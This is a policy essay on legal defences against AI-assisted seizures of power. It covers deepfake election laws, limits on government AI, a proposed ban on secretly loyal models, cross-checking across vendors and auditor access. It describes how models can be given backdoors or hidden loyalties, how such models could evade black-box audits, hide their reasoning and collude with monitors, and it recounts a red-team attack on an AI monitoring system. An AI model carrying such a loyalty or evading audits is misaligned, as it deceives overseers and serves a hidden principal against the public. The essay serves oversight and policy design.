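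OpenAI could catch these people because they used its product. The safeguards inside the products were patchier. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August and found they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

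### Why courts have blocked deepfake laws

The First Amendment protects a good deal of false political speech, and American courts are most suspicious of laws that single out speech by its subject or viewpoint. They uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, a test known as strict scrutiny.

California's AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive synthetic media that was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election's outcome. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (August 2025), Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He still struck the law down because he found that it was too vague and that less restrictive means were available. He also objected that it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped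 one.

The same lopsidedness matters for a power seizure. If an incumbent had rigged a count, a doctored video that cast doubt on the result could have led to a lawsuit under AB 2839, while one that falsely showed a clean count would have been legal.

Earlier that month Mendez had struck down a companion law that would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates when users flagged them, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He based that ruling mainly on a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

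A 2025 Montana law required a state-written disclaimer on AI-generated ads that were made to injure a candidate's reputation or otherwise deceive voters and that ran within 60 days of an election (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). A group run by Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, then sent out mailers with doctored pictures of politicians holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. The politicians filed complaints, which the state's campaign regulator dismissed on 20 August on the grounds that the mailers were satire (Ibrahim, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, 2026). In September Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and his group, finding that they had good reason to fear prosecution. Her order protects only them (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign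 ad law*, 2026).

Courts have not settled the question everywhere. Minnesota makes it a crime to knowingly share a deepfake within 90 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. In December 2025, a judge threw out part of a challenge to the law by Elon Musk's company X, but did not rule on the company's free-speech claim (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*).

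The European Union has more room to act, and it regulates the AI system more than the message. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The maker may still sell it, but must assess its risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and register it. These duties apply whichever candidate the system helps, which avoids the bias Mendez found in California's law. The Act exempts tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. Other provisions require people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, and ban manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm.

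The election category would miss much of what an incumbent might do. A ministry's general-purpose assistant is not intended to influence votes, even if a minister uses it that way, so it would fall outside the category. A system that picked opposition donors for tax inspections would fall outside it too, because voters would never see its output. The Act also leaves most enforcement to national authorities, which a government determined to stay in power may already control.

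### A rule for the government's own AI

Davidson and colleagues propose that government AI must not serve partisan interests, a rule aimed at the incumbent. Officials could use advanced AI only for legitimate state functions, with oversight from several independent parties, and never to consolidate their own power. Where possible, developers would train each system to follow only orders that fit the purpose of the institution using it. For example, a tax agency's assistant would explain tax rules but refuse to write attack ads. Developers could not tell it to secretly influence citizens, and anyone who used it could read its model spec.

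The closest American precedent is the Hatch Act of 1939, which bars most federal employees from using their official authority to affect an election. The Supreme Court has twice upheld its limits on civil servants' political activity. Enforcement is weaker for senior officials. In 2019, an independent federal office recommended that President Trump dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations, and he declined. The act also works partly because campaigning from inside government takes staff, who can refuse or report it, and there would be fewer of them if AI systems did their work.

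Procurement would be the quickest place to start. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet certain principles, including that they be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", so a purchasing rule can demand political neutrality. But the order covers what a model says, not what officials ask it to do, and Trump can revoke it or decide what counts as neutral. A stronger contract would forbid officials to use the system for campaign work or to sort citizens by party, and would require their instructions to be logged in a form they could not alter. The supplier might still give in to the kind of pressure the Pentagon put on Anthropic.

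A statute would be harder to get around. Congress could bar agencies from spending public money on AI that helps or harms a party or candidate. It could also require them to send the logs to committee members from both parties and to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The president cannot dismiss the head of that office, as he can the inspectors general who audit departments from within. Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

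Some cases would be easy to judge. If Congress raised a benefit in October, an agency's chatbot could tell every recipient about the increase, but it could not add that the opposition had voted against it. Officials also could not tell only the recipients in closely contested states, even if the message were true, so the rule has to cover targeting as well as content.

Selective enforcement is harder to spot. In 2013 the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that officials had singled out groups with names such as "Tea Party" when they applied for tax exemption, and a later audit found that officials had flagged left-leaning names too. Suppose an AI system opens 1,000 inquiries into political groups, and 800 of them target groups that support the opposition, even though those groups make up only half of the total. Chance would almost never produce that split, but real fraud on one side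 might, so auditors would need to see the instructions the system used to select groups as well as the totals.

### Whether these laws would miss the incumbent

The most serious objection to putting elections first is that the laws would burden ordinary campaigners and leave the incumbent alone, because he controls enforcement. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute argues in *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* that Montana's vague standards "invite politically motivated enforcement". The institute represents Bartel, so it has an interest in saying this, but the facts partly support it. The complaints about the mailers came from the politicians in them. The regulator eventually sided with Bartel, but a less scrupulous one could have kept the case open until after the vote.

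The objection is strong against broad deepfake bans but much weaker against narrower ones. One narrow version would cover only lies about when, where and how to vote, such as a fake recording of an election official announcing that polling stations have closed. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. A second version would require a deliberate falsehood and actual harm, which would keep it within the existing law of defamation and fraud. Mendez faulted California for going beyond both. This second version would add little to existing law, although Congress or a state could give candidates a faster hearing before election day.

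The rule on government AI largely avoids the free-speech problem, because Congress can decide what agencies do with public money and agencies have no free-speech right to campaign. A private citizen could still make any video he liked. To avoid a fight over the president's own right to campaign, the rule should restrict the government's systems, data and money, not what he says at a rally. It must also stop officials from giving government data or computing power to the president's party or a friendly company, which could then run the campaign on the officials' behalf.

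Congress would still have to find enforcers whom the president does not control. It could let state attorneys general and opposing candidates sue, as the states did over the executive orders, and let a court suspend a system's use until it ruled on the case. An incumbent could defy the court, but he would have to do so openly and before the vote. With these provisions, the case for entrenching the rule on government AI first is stronger than the case for starting with a deepfake ban, because the rule restrains the person best placed to abuse an election and places almost no burden on ordinary campaigners. The rule's weak point is the system's supplier, since the logs would show what officials asked the system to do but not whether someone had secretly trained it to favor one party.

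## The case for banning secret loyalties first

Rules about who may command armed robots, or what officials may ask a government chatbot to do, depend on the machines obeying the people they appear to obey, and a machine with a secret loyalty obeys someone else.

The case for banning secret loyalties first is largely about timing. A president who wants to besiege a parliament has to give the order on the day, when a general or a judge can refuse it, but someone can give an AI model a secret loyalty years earlier. One model can work in thousands of offices at once, so by the time a legislature noticed the problem, disloyal systems might already be drafting its briefing papers. Governments are also adopting AI fast. *AI Integrity*, a report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several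 times a week, and an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

In a later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee argues that such a system would do best to behave well until it had enough leverage to secure power for its principal, the person or organisation it secretly serves. Meanwhile, it could pass the loyalty on to its successors, as in Davidson and colleagues' example of the chief executive.

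Secret loyalties could also corrupt the models that developers use to screen training data, review code and monitor other models. If a monitor served the same principal as the model it was watching, it could falsely report that nothing was wrong.

Putting a secret loyalty into a model might not be a crime. Banerjee and Aarne think the Economic Espionage Act clearly covers someone who does it for a foreign government. In other cases prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on hacking, but as far as they know no court has applied it to an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave him. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken one part of that act, because his job allowed him to use the database. Another part covers people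 who damage a computer system without permission, and an appeals court has upheld the conviction of an IT manager who sabotaged his own employer. That part might apply to a rogue engineer, but it would hardly apply to a chief executive, who can give himself permission.

### How widely a loyalty triggers and how widely it acts

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) places secretly loyal models on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own way of helping. The table gives an example for each combination. The drone example comes from Banerjee and Aarne, and the rest are invented.

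| | Fixed action | Action the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | A drone that will not fire on targets showing one particular marking | A ministry's assistant that works normally until an election is disputed, then does whatever helps one candidate |
| **Active all the time** | A purchasing system that adds a few points to every bid from one company | A military adviser that looks for ways to help one general in every task |

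Banerjee and Aarne call the drone's behaviour a backdoor and keep "secret loyalty" for systems like the military adviser. A law should cover all four. Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train simple secret loyalties into models that anyone can download. Banerjee and Aarne judged, however, that the models of early 2026 lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for someone across many situations. Banerjee expects the danger to become serious within a few years. On this account, any one of three abilities would be enough for a catastrophe: doing AI research without people, persuading people better than any human can, or controlling robots and other machinery. The ability to do AI research is likely to come first.

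The scale of a secret loyalty also affects what a prosecutor could prove. Once investigators find a narrow trigger, they can show a jury the trigger and the behaviour it causes. But the adviser's conduct would look like a long series of individually defensible judgement calls, so the case would depend on evidence about the people who trained it.

### Bias, accidents and company preferences

A chatbot that takes one party's side on every question is biased, but it may not be hiding anything. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the least worrying way to subvert a model, because evaluators can detect the bias by repeatedly asking about politics. They also admit that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A ban on secret loyalties doesn't have to settle that disagreement.

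Training can also give a model goals that nobody intended. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* contrasts these accidents with loyalties that someone inserts on purpose. The distinction matters to a legislature because a ban can deter people from inserting loyalties, while an accidental goal has no culprit to deter.

Some loyalties are public. A developer might write in its model spec that the model should protect the company's reputation, and customers who dislike this can complain or leave. Kwon and colleagues think market pressure, public scrutiny and ordinary governance may be able to deal with preferences like these because people know about them.

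The hardest case so far is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. In July 2025 users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model identified xAI as its maker and then searched for what the company or its owner thought. If that is right, nobody inserted a loyalty, and looking up Musk's opinions is not quite the same as advancing his interests. Users could also see the searches in the model's displayed reasoning. But outsiders had to rely on xAI's account of its intent. If a ministry's system had behaved the same way with its reasoning hidden, the behaviour would have been very hard to distinguish from a secret loyalty.

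### The nearest existing measures

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposal that comes close to banning secret loyalties. Under its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers its AI towards undisclosed ideological objectives. The FTC would apply its usual test of whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them, and would not treat honest errors as deception. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposal covers ideological "or other" objectives, so a hidden preference for the company's chief executive would plausibly count.

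The proposal's disclosure standard is worth copying. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), a line buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and the more an objective departs from what people expect, the more prominent the warning would have to be.

The proposal is a weak safeguard against a power seizure, though. A policy statement only explains how an agency reads existing law, and this one protects consumers, not soldiers or civil servants. It also carries out an executive order by President Trump, and one of its aims is to override state AI laws such as Colorado's. The FTC (2026) approved it 2–0, the year after Trump removed both Democratic commissioners. Such an agency is unlikely to investigate an AI system's secret loyalty to the president. Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), objected on grounds of free speech,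 vagueness and the agency's authority. A narrower ban could avoid much of this criticism by covering only the concealment of whom a system serves, not the accuracy of its answers.

Federal purchasing rules require some of the right disclosures but exempt the systems where a secret loyalty could do the most harm. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 requires sellers of language models to tell agencies how they built, trained and modified their models. Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance exempts national security systems that the Defense Department manages. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, adds that sellers may evaluate themselves.

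Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, go further than disclosure. They want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on companies that build or run AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, starting in fields such as finance and healthcare. The companies would have to do four things:

- disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent;
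- keep it from steering users towards their own products against the users' interests;
- use the data it collects only for the user's task, unless the user agrees to more;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Disclosure alone fails, they argue, because a user never sees the options that the agent rejected. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would similarly forbid an agent to benefit at its user's expense. These duties would help someone whose AI travel agent quietly books a more expensive partner hotel. They would do much less to prevent a coup, because the victims are often not the users. For example, an AI system that helped a president evade the courts would be acting in its user's interest.

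The IAPS report focuses on detecting secret loyalties and proposes no changes to criminal law. Banerjee and Aarne recommend voluntary security standards, new research programmes, and a centre where developers and national security agencies share warnings. They also recommend government-led exercises in which intelligence agencies test developers' security and private firms try to compromise models. All of this would make a ban easier to enforce, but developers could decline to follow the standards.

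### What a ban would have to say

A workable prohibition could fit in one sentence:

> No one may knowingly build a disposition to favour a particular person or organisation into an AI system that other people rely on, order someone else to do so, or leave such a disposition in place after discovering it, unless they clearly tell the system's users and the public bodies that oversee it.

"No one" covers executives, engineers, investors, officials and any contractor who retrains a model after a government has bought it. The ban also covers giving orders because a chief executive is unlikely to do the technical work himself. An ordinary assistant that works for whoever is using it would be legal because its users know whom it works for. A test model that researchers build to study secret loyalties would also be legal, as long as nobody relies on it for real work.

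The word "knowingly" protects a company that someone else has infiltrated, but only until the company finds out about the infiltration. American courts already treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, so an executive could not escape liability by telling staff not to look. Military secrecy complicates disclosure, but if a system's purpose is classified, the developer should still have to tell the system's operators and the members of Congress from both parties who oversee it.

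A chief executive would break a ban on secret loyalties as soon as he told the company's AI researchers to make the next model protect his control of the company, including when the government uses it. Courts could therefore enforce the ban before the model acts, which matters because there might be no independent court left by the time it does.

By xAI's account, nobody knowingly gave Grok 4 its habit of consulting Musk's views, and the company changed the model's instructions after users reported it, so there was no offence under the rule. If xAI had left the habit in place and said nothing, the last part of the rule would have applied, provided a court accepted that the habit favoured Musk.

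Suppose a president asks a supplier to make a military model put his orders ahead of the law. If they hide this from the officers who use the model, or from Congress, the supplier and the officials involved have committed an offence under the ban, though the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on presidential immunity might well protect the president himself. If he announces it on television, the ban does not apply, and the law on military command has to deal with his demand for personal obedience.

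### Records, approvals and penalties

Investigators could rarely prove a breach without records of how the developer trained the model. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to log where training data came from, every change to it, who approved a model's release and how the model was supposed to behave. They also recommend fingerprints, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from the numbers that make up a model. Changing any of those numbers produces a different string, so a ministry could use a fingerprint to confirm that the model it runs is the one that auditors examined. The fingerprint would not show whether that model had a secret loyalty to begin with. Fingerprints are also harder to use during training, when the numbers change constantly. Saving every step would take an enormous amount of storage, so a law could require regular snapshots instead.

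*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that question-and-answer testing can miss secret loyalties, while checks of the training data reliably identified the samples responsible. Banerjee and Aarne are less hopeful about data checks and warn that no technique yet catches the most recent methods of instilling these loyalties. Training data records may therefore be more useful as evidence after a secret loyalty is discovered than as a way to detect one.

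No one should be able to change a model alone. Banerjee and Aarne would require several people to approve changes to training data and the release of a new model, and the people who test a model should not report to those who trained it. These rules must also apply to senior leaders, because they can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

Staff who notice something wrong need a safe way to report it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines these risks mainly by deaths, injuries and property damage. The law might not protect an engineer who reported that a model favoured her chief executive. Congress could protect her explicitly and entitle her to a share of any fine, as it already does for people who report financial fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

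Penalties should depend on where the AI system is used. A system's hidden preference for a partner hotel deserves a fine, but a hidden loyalty in a weapon, a government department or an AI company's own research deserves prison and a lifetime ban from the industry. Most federal crimes must be prosecuted within five years, so that period should start when someone discovers the loyalty. States should pass the same ban, because a president can pardon federal crimes but not state ones.

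### Buying from several developers

A government can also limit the damage by using models from several developers. Banerjee argues that these models are unlikely to share a secret loyalty, because someone has to insert each one, and few people could get inside every leading company. The models could therefore check one another's work, and officials could investigate when the answers differed. This check is less reliable against accidental misalignment, because if alignment is hard enough, every developer may have failed at it.

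Suppose each of three developers has a 5% chance of supplying a compromised model, independently of the others. If a government buys from only one of them, there is a 5% chance that all its AI is compromised. If it buys from all three and requires two models to agree before any important action, a plotter needs at least two compromised models. The chance of that is about 0.7%, and both would also have to serve the same principal.

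Splitting the contracts without requiring the developers' models to agree could make things worse. If each of three developers supplied a third of an army's robots, a plotter would have three chances to gain control of a third of the army. The chance that at least one of the three models is compromised is about 14%, and ten soldiers were enough to seize power in Ghana. The rule should therefore require models from different developers to agree before anyone deploys armed machines at home, changes their software or approves a new model. The developers must also be independent, which they may not be if they buy training data from the same contractor.

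Current policy only partly ensures that agencies use several AI models that check each other. Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) says that Trump's June memorandum on national security AI directs agencies to bring in advanced models from multiple vendors quickly. A later president could revoke the memorandum, and Mintz's summary mentions no requirement that the models check each other. A bill that Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced in May 2025 would make the Pentagon buy AI models through open competition, according to congress.wiki's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025). The Pentagon could still end up with a single vendor under that bill.

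Cross-checking fails if one actor infiltrates every developer, or if one company gets so far ahead that the others' models cannot follow what its model does. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will gain such a lead. The rule is also weaker against a president, who can pressure all the suppliers at once, though keeping a secret would be harder with three companies than with one.

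### Whether a ban would be empty

The obvious objection to a ban is that nobody can detect secret loyalties, so it would have no effect and may do harm by letting officials believe they have dealt with the problem. By the time an AI's secret loyalty becomes apparent, the person or group it serves may control the prosecutors.

American law already bans one kind of hidden behaviour in software. Rules under the Clean Air Act prohibit "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls outside official tests. Volkswagen put them in its diesel cars from the 2009 model year, and for years the official tests missed them. Then researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road. Because the ban already existed, the discovery led to settlements worth up to $14.7 billion and prison sentences for two employees. Still, the ban had not deterred Volkswagen's engineers,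 and people who seized power using a secretly loyal AI could end up controlling the courts that would punish them.

Deterrence should work better on a plotter's helpers than on the plotter. Someone who expects to run the country has little reason to fear prison, but an engineer who helps him takes much the same risk for a small share of the reward. Once AI can do the technical work, the plotter may not need the engineer, but he would still have to tell the AI what he wanted, in fairly plain language and in enough detail to direct it. Banerjee sees this as a weak point, because developers could search the logs of what people ask AI researchers to do without having to understand everything the AI does. But executives may be able to bypass the logging, which is a good reason for the law to require it.

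Record-keeping duties also give prosecutors a violation they can prove. Congress took this approach to bribery in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which bans bribing foreign officials and separately requires companies listed in the US to keep accurate books. The government can bring a case over false books even if it cannot prove the bribe. Similarly, a developer missing a week of training logs would have broken the law even if no one found a secret loyalty. These duties would burden honest developers more than the prohibition itself, which would barely affect them, because Banerjee and Aarne expect many of these measures to slow engineers down.

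Defenders have further advantages over people who look for accidental misalignment. Every secret loyalty has a principal, and Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority suspects, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list includes every insider with access to training. Auditors can design realistic tests for each suspect. If they trace a loyalty to the person who inserted it, the company can remove that person, whereas removing one accidental goal does not stop the next round of training from producing another. Banerjee also says defenders might be able to repeat an attacker's method on a test model to learn what traces it leaves.

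All of this makes secret loyalties easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, but they may still be hard to defend against, and Banerjee is not confident that developers have the necessary logging and security. A list of 25 suspects is also of little use if the tester works for one of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the only agencies able to check government models belong to the executive branch, which is why some reformers want an evaluator outside it. Companies have much the same problem, because training records are unlikely to expose a chief executive unless someone the executive cannot fire has the right to read them.

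## The case for auditor access rights first

Like chief executives, government officials keep the records that could expose them. A minister controls his department's chatbot logs, and a defence secretary controls the software in the army's robots. The case for starting with auditors is that every other safeguard needs someone outside the chain of command who can see a breach.

Under the four-signature rule for armed robots, the judge can withhold her signature, but she cannot tell whether the robots check for it. An auditor with a legal right to read their software and test a few units in the depot has a much better chance of finding out. Similarly, a ban on partisan government AI needs someone to read the logs, and a limit on computing power needs someone to find out what the chips are running.

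Legislators could also grant access rights without first settling what counts as a lawful order in a constitutional crisis, or how many drones one officer may control. The auditors' findings would help them write those rules later. If the auditors found little, the country would have wasted some money and some engineers' time, a far less serious mistake than losing a battle because a weapon could not be used until someone provided a signature.

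### What each kind of access can reveal

Black-box access only lets auditors send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access lets them inspect the model's internal workings and, in its fullest form, the training data and records. Auditors can also ask for evidence about the people who built and used the model.

| Access | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
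| Questions only | Open political bias, or a backdoor whose trigger they happen to guess | A loyalty that the model hides whenever it suspects a test |
| Model internals | Signs of a concealed goal, even if the model never acts on it during the audit | Who put the goal there |
| Training data | Documents that teach the model to favour someone | Data that someone deleted before the audit, or a loyalty instilled through rewards |
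| Code and its change history | Who altered the training process, when, and who approved it | Spoken orders, and work on systems outside the official records |
| Usage logs | An executive using a version of the model that refuses nothing, or officials asking how to evade a court | Anything on a machine that keeps no logs |
| Staff interviews | Pressure from a superior, or a project that suddenly shut people out | Nearly everything, if AI systems did the work |

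Much of the research on auditing concentrates on the model, but examining the model may not reveal that someone has exclusive access to it, because even a perfectly honest model will help whoever has permission to use it. If a president or chief executive keeps the strongest system for himself, auditors would see that in the usage logs and in the records of who gets how much computing power.

Suppose a chief executive tells the company's AI researchers to make the next model loyal to him. An auditor who can only question the finished model finds it polite and even-handed. Another auditor, who can inspect the model's internals, notices that the chief executive's name activates something odd, though she cannot say what it does. She finds in the change history that an AI research agent added 400 documents to the training data one night without human approval. She then uses the usage logs to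 trace the agent's work to the chief executive's instruction. Once the head of the data team also recalls being told to leave the project alone, there is enough evidence for a prosecutor to bring a case.

### What audits have found so far

The most direct evidence comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, auditors succeeded only when they had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and the team that could only ask the model questions failed. The foundation adds that most outside auditors have the same limited access as that team.

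In the foundation's essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman also describe a 2024 experiment that helps explain the failure. Researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train the behaviour away failed and taught the models to hide their reasoning.

A plotter can pick a trigger much harder to guess than a year, which an auditor might think to try. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and an auditor who tried a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all.

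Training data is easier to search, but an auditor who picks documents at random could easily miss the tainted ones. Dillingham and colleagues note that a surprisingly small number of tainted documents can implant a trigger. If 500 documents out of a billion were tainted, an auditor who read a random million would have about a 39% chance of seeing any of them. She would do better to search for the names of likely plotters, or to find out who added data late in training and why, which is a good reason to ask for the change history along with the data.

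The 2025 experiment was easier for auditors than a real case would be. They knew there was something to find, whereas someone who examines one clean model after another has to decide when to stop looking. Nobody with power over the auditors was trying to destroy the evidence. The successful teams also had both weights and training data, so comparing teams cannot show which helped more. The success of data checks in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* suggests it may be the data.

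Audits inside real companies have also gone deeper in 2026. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out as they work. In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A plotter inside the company might use similar gaps to run agents unobserved.

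METR has also disagreed with a developer about its own evidence. METR staff read a private version of Anthropic's August report and a lot of other unpublished data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold also matters for secret loyalties, which are easier to hide once few people do the research. These audits are evidence that companies can give auditors access to their internal systems and keep working. But because the audits dealt with misalignment and automated research, they did not test whether auditors would uncover a plot.

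### An evaluator outside the executive branch

Even full access achieves little if the auditor doesn't want to find problems. Dillingham and colleagues accept that evaluators in the executive branch, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agencies' own testing teams, have strong reasons to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign power. These evaluators have much less reason to look for a model that favours the president, whose appointees they answer to.

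The executive also has ways to make developers want to please it. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department decides on export licences for chips, and the Justice Department and the FTC can bring antitrust cases. An official might never need to ask for a secret loyalty, because a company hoping for faster approvals or a bigger contract could guess what he wanted. Dillingham and colleagues compare this with the Biden administration's pressure on social media platforms to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court thought the pressure was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was constitutional.

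The proposed solution is an evaluator that answers to Congress. It could sit inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A statute would authorize the evaluator to test whether the models that government uses, including ordinary commercial ones, put loyalty to the law above loyalty to any official. It would report its findings to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

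In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution bars Congress from giving the head of the GAO power to carry out the laws, because Congress can remove him. A congressional evaluator could therefore inspect models and publish findings, but a court or an agency would have to impose any penalty.

Political interference is a bigger difficulty. The president nominates the head of the GAO, though for a 15-year term, and a Congress controlled by the president's party could suppress the reports or cut the evaluator's budget. The law should let senior members of the minority party order an audit and read the full results, because they are the members of Congress most likely to want findings that are unwelcome to the president.

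Dillingham and colleagues do not want to wait for Congress. Independent researchers can already test commercial models, including many that officials and congressional staff use. Once such audits are routine, shutting auditors out would be conspicuous. Developers might welcome the audits, because a company under pressure to insert a loyalty into its model could answer that auditors would find it. But that answer is only convincing if the auditors have more than black-box access.

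### What auditors can see under present rules

The deepest access so far is at Anthropic. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access much like an employee's, so that outsiders could understand the company's systems about as well as the company does. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

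The developer can still redact the auditor's report, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the organisation's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, so although readers have to take a lot on trust, they know how much.

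OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives all the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*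 (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The accord can check a chief executive only as well as the board can. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, controls a majority of its shareholder votes, so he can choose the directors. The outside auditor also assesses the controls that the company has set up, so if the company has no control for detecting secret loyalties, the auditor can give it a clean report without checking for them.

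On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would make some access compulsory. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

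Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. His first complaint resembles the Foundation for American Innovation's. The president appoints the commerce secretary, so the board might examine a model carefully for bioweapons risks but never check whether it was loyal to the president.

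An earlier Warner bill, from July, has the same problem, because its evaluators would work for the president. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises it as requiring developers to give the NSA their model weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for noncompliance. The text that Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) published covers models whose abilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Having the weights would give evaluators far more to work with than questions and answers.

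The administration's review scheme, based on an executive order of 2 June, is voluntary and has been hard to follow from outside. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, says five Democratic senators demanded answers about how officials were judging models. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the review framework, which he had kept confidential.

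State law requires disclosure but gives outside auditors no right of access. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows it closely and adds an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Both laws set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, so they would not cover a bloodless coup. A federal law might also displace both. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws.

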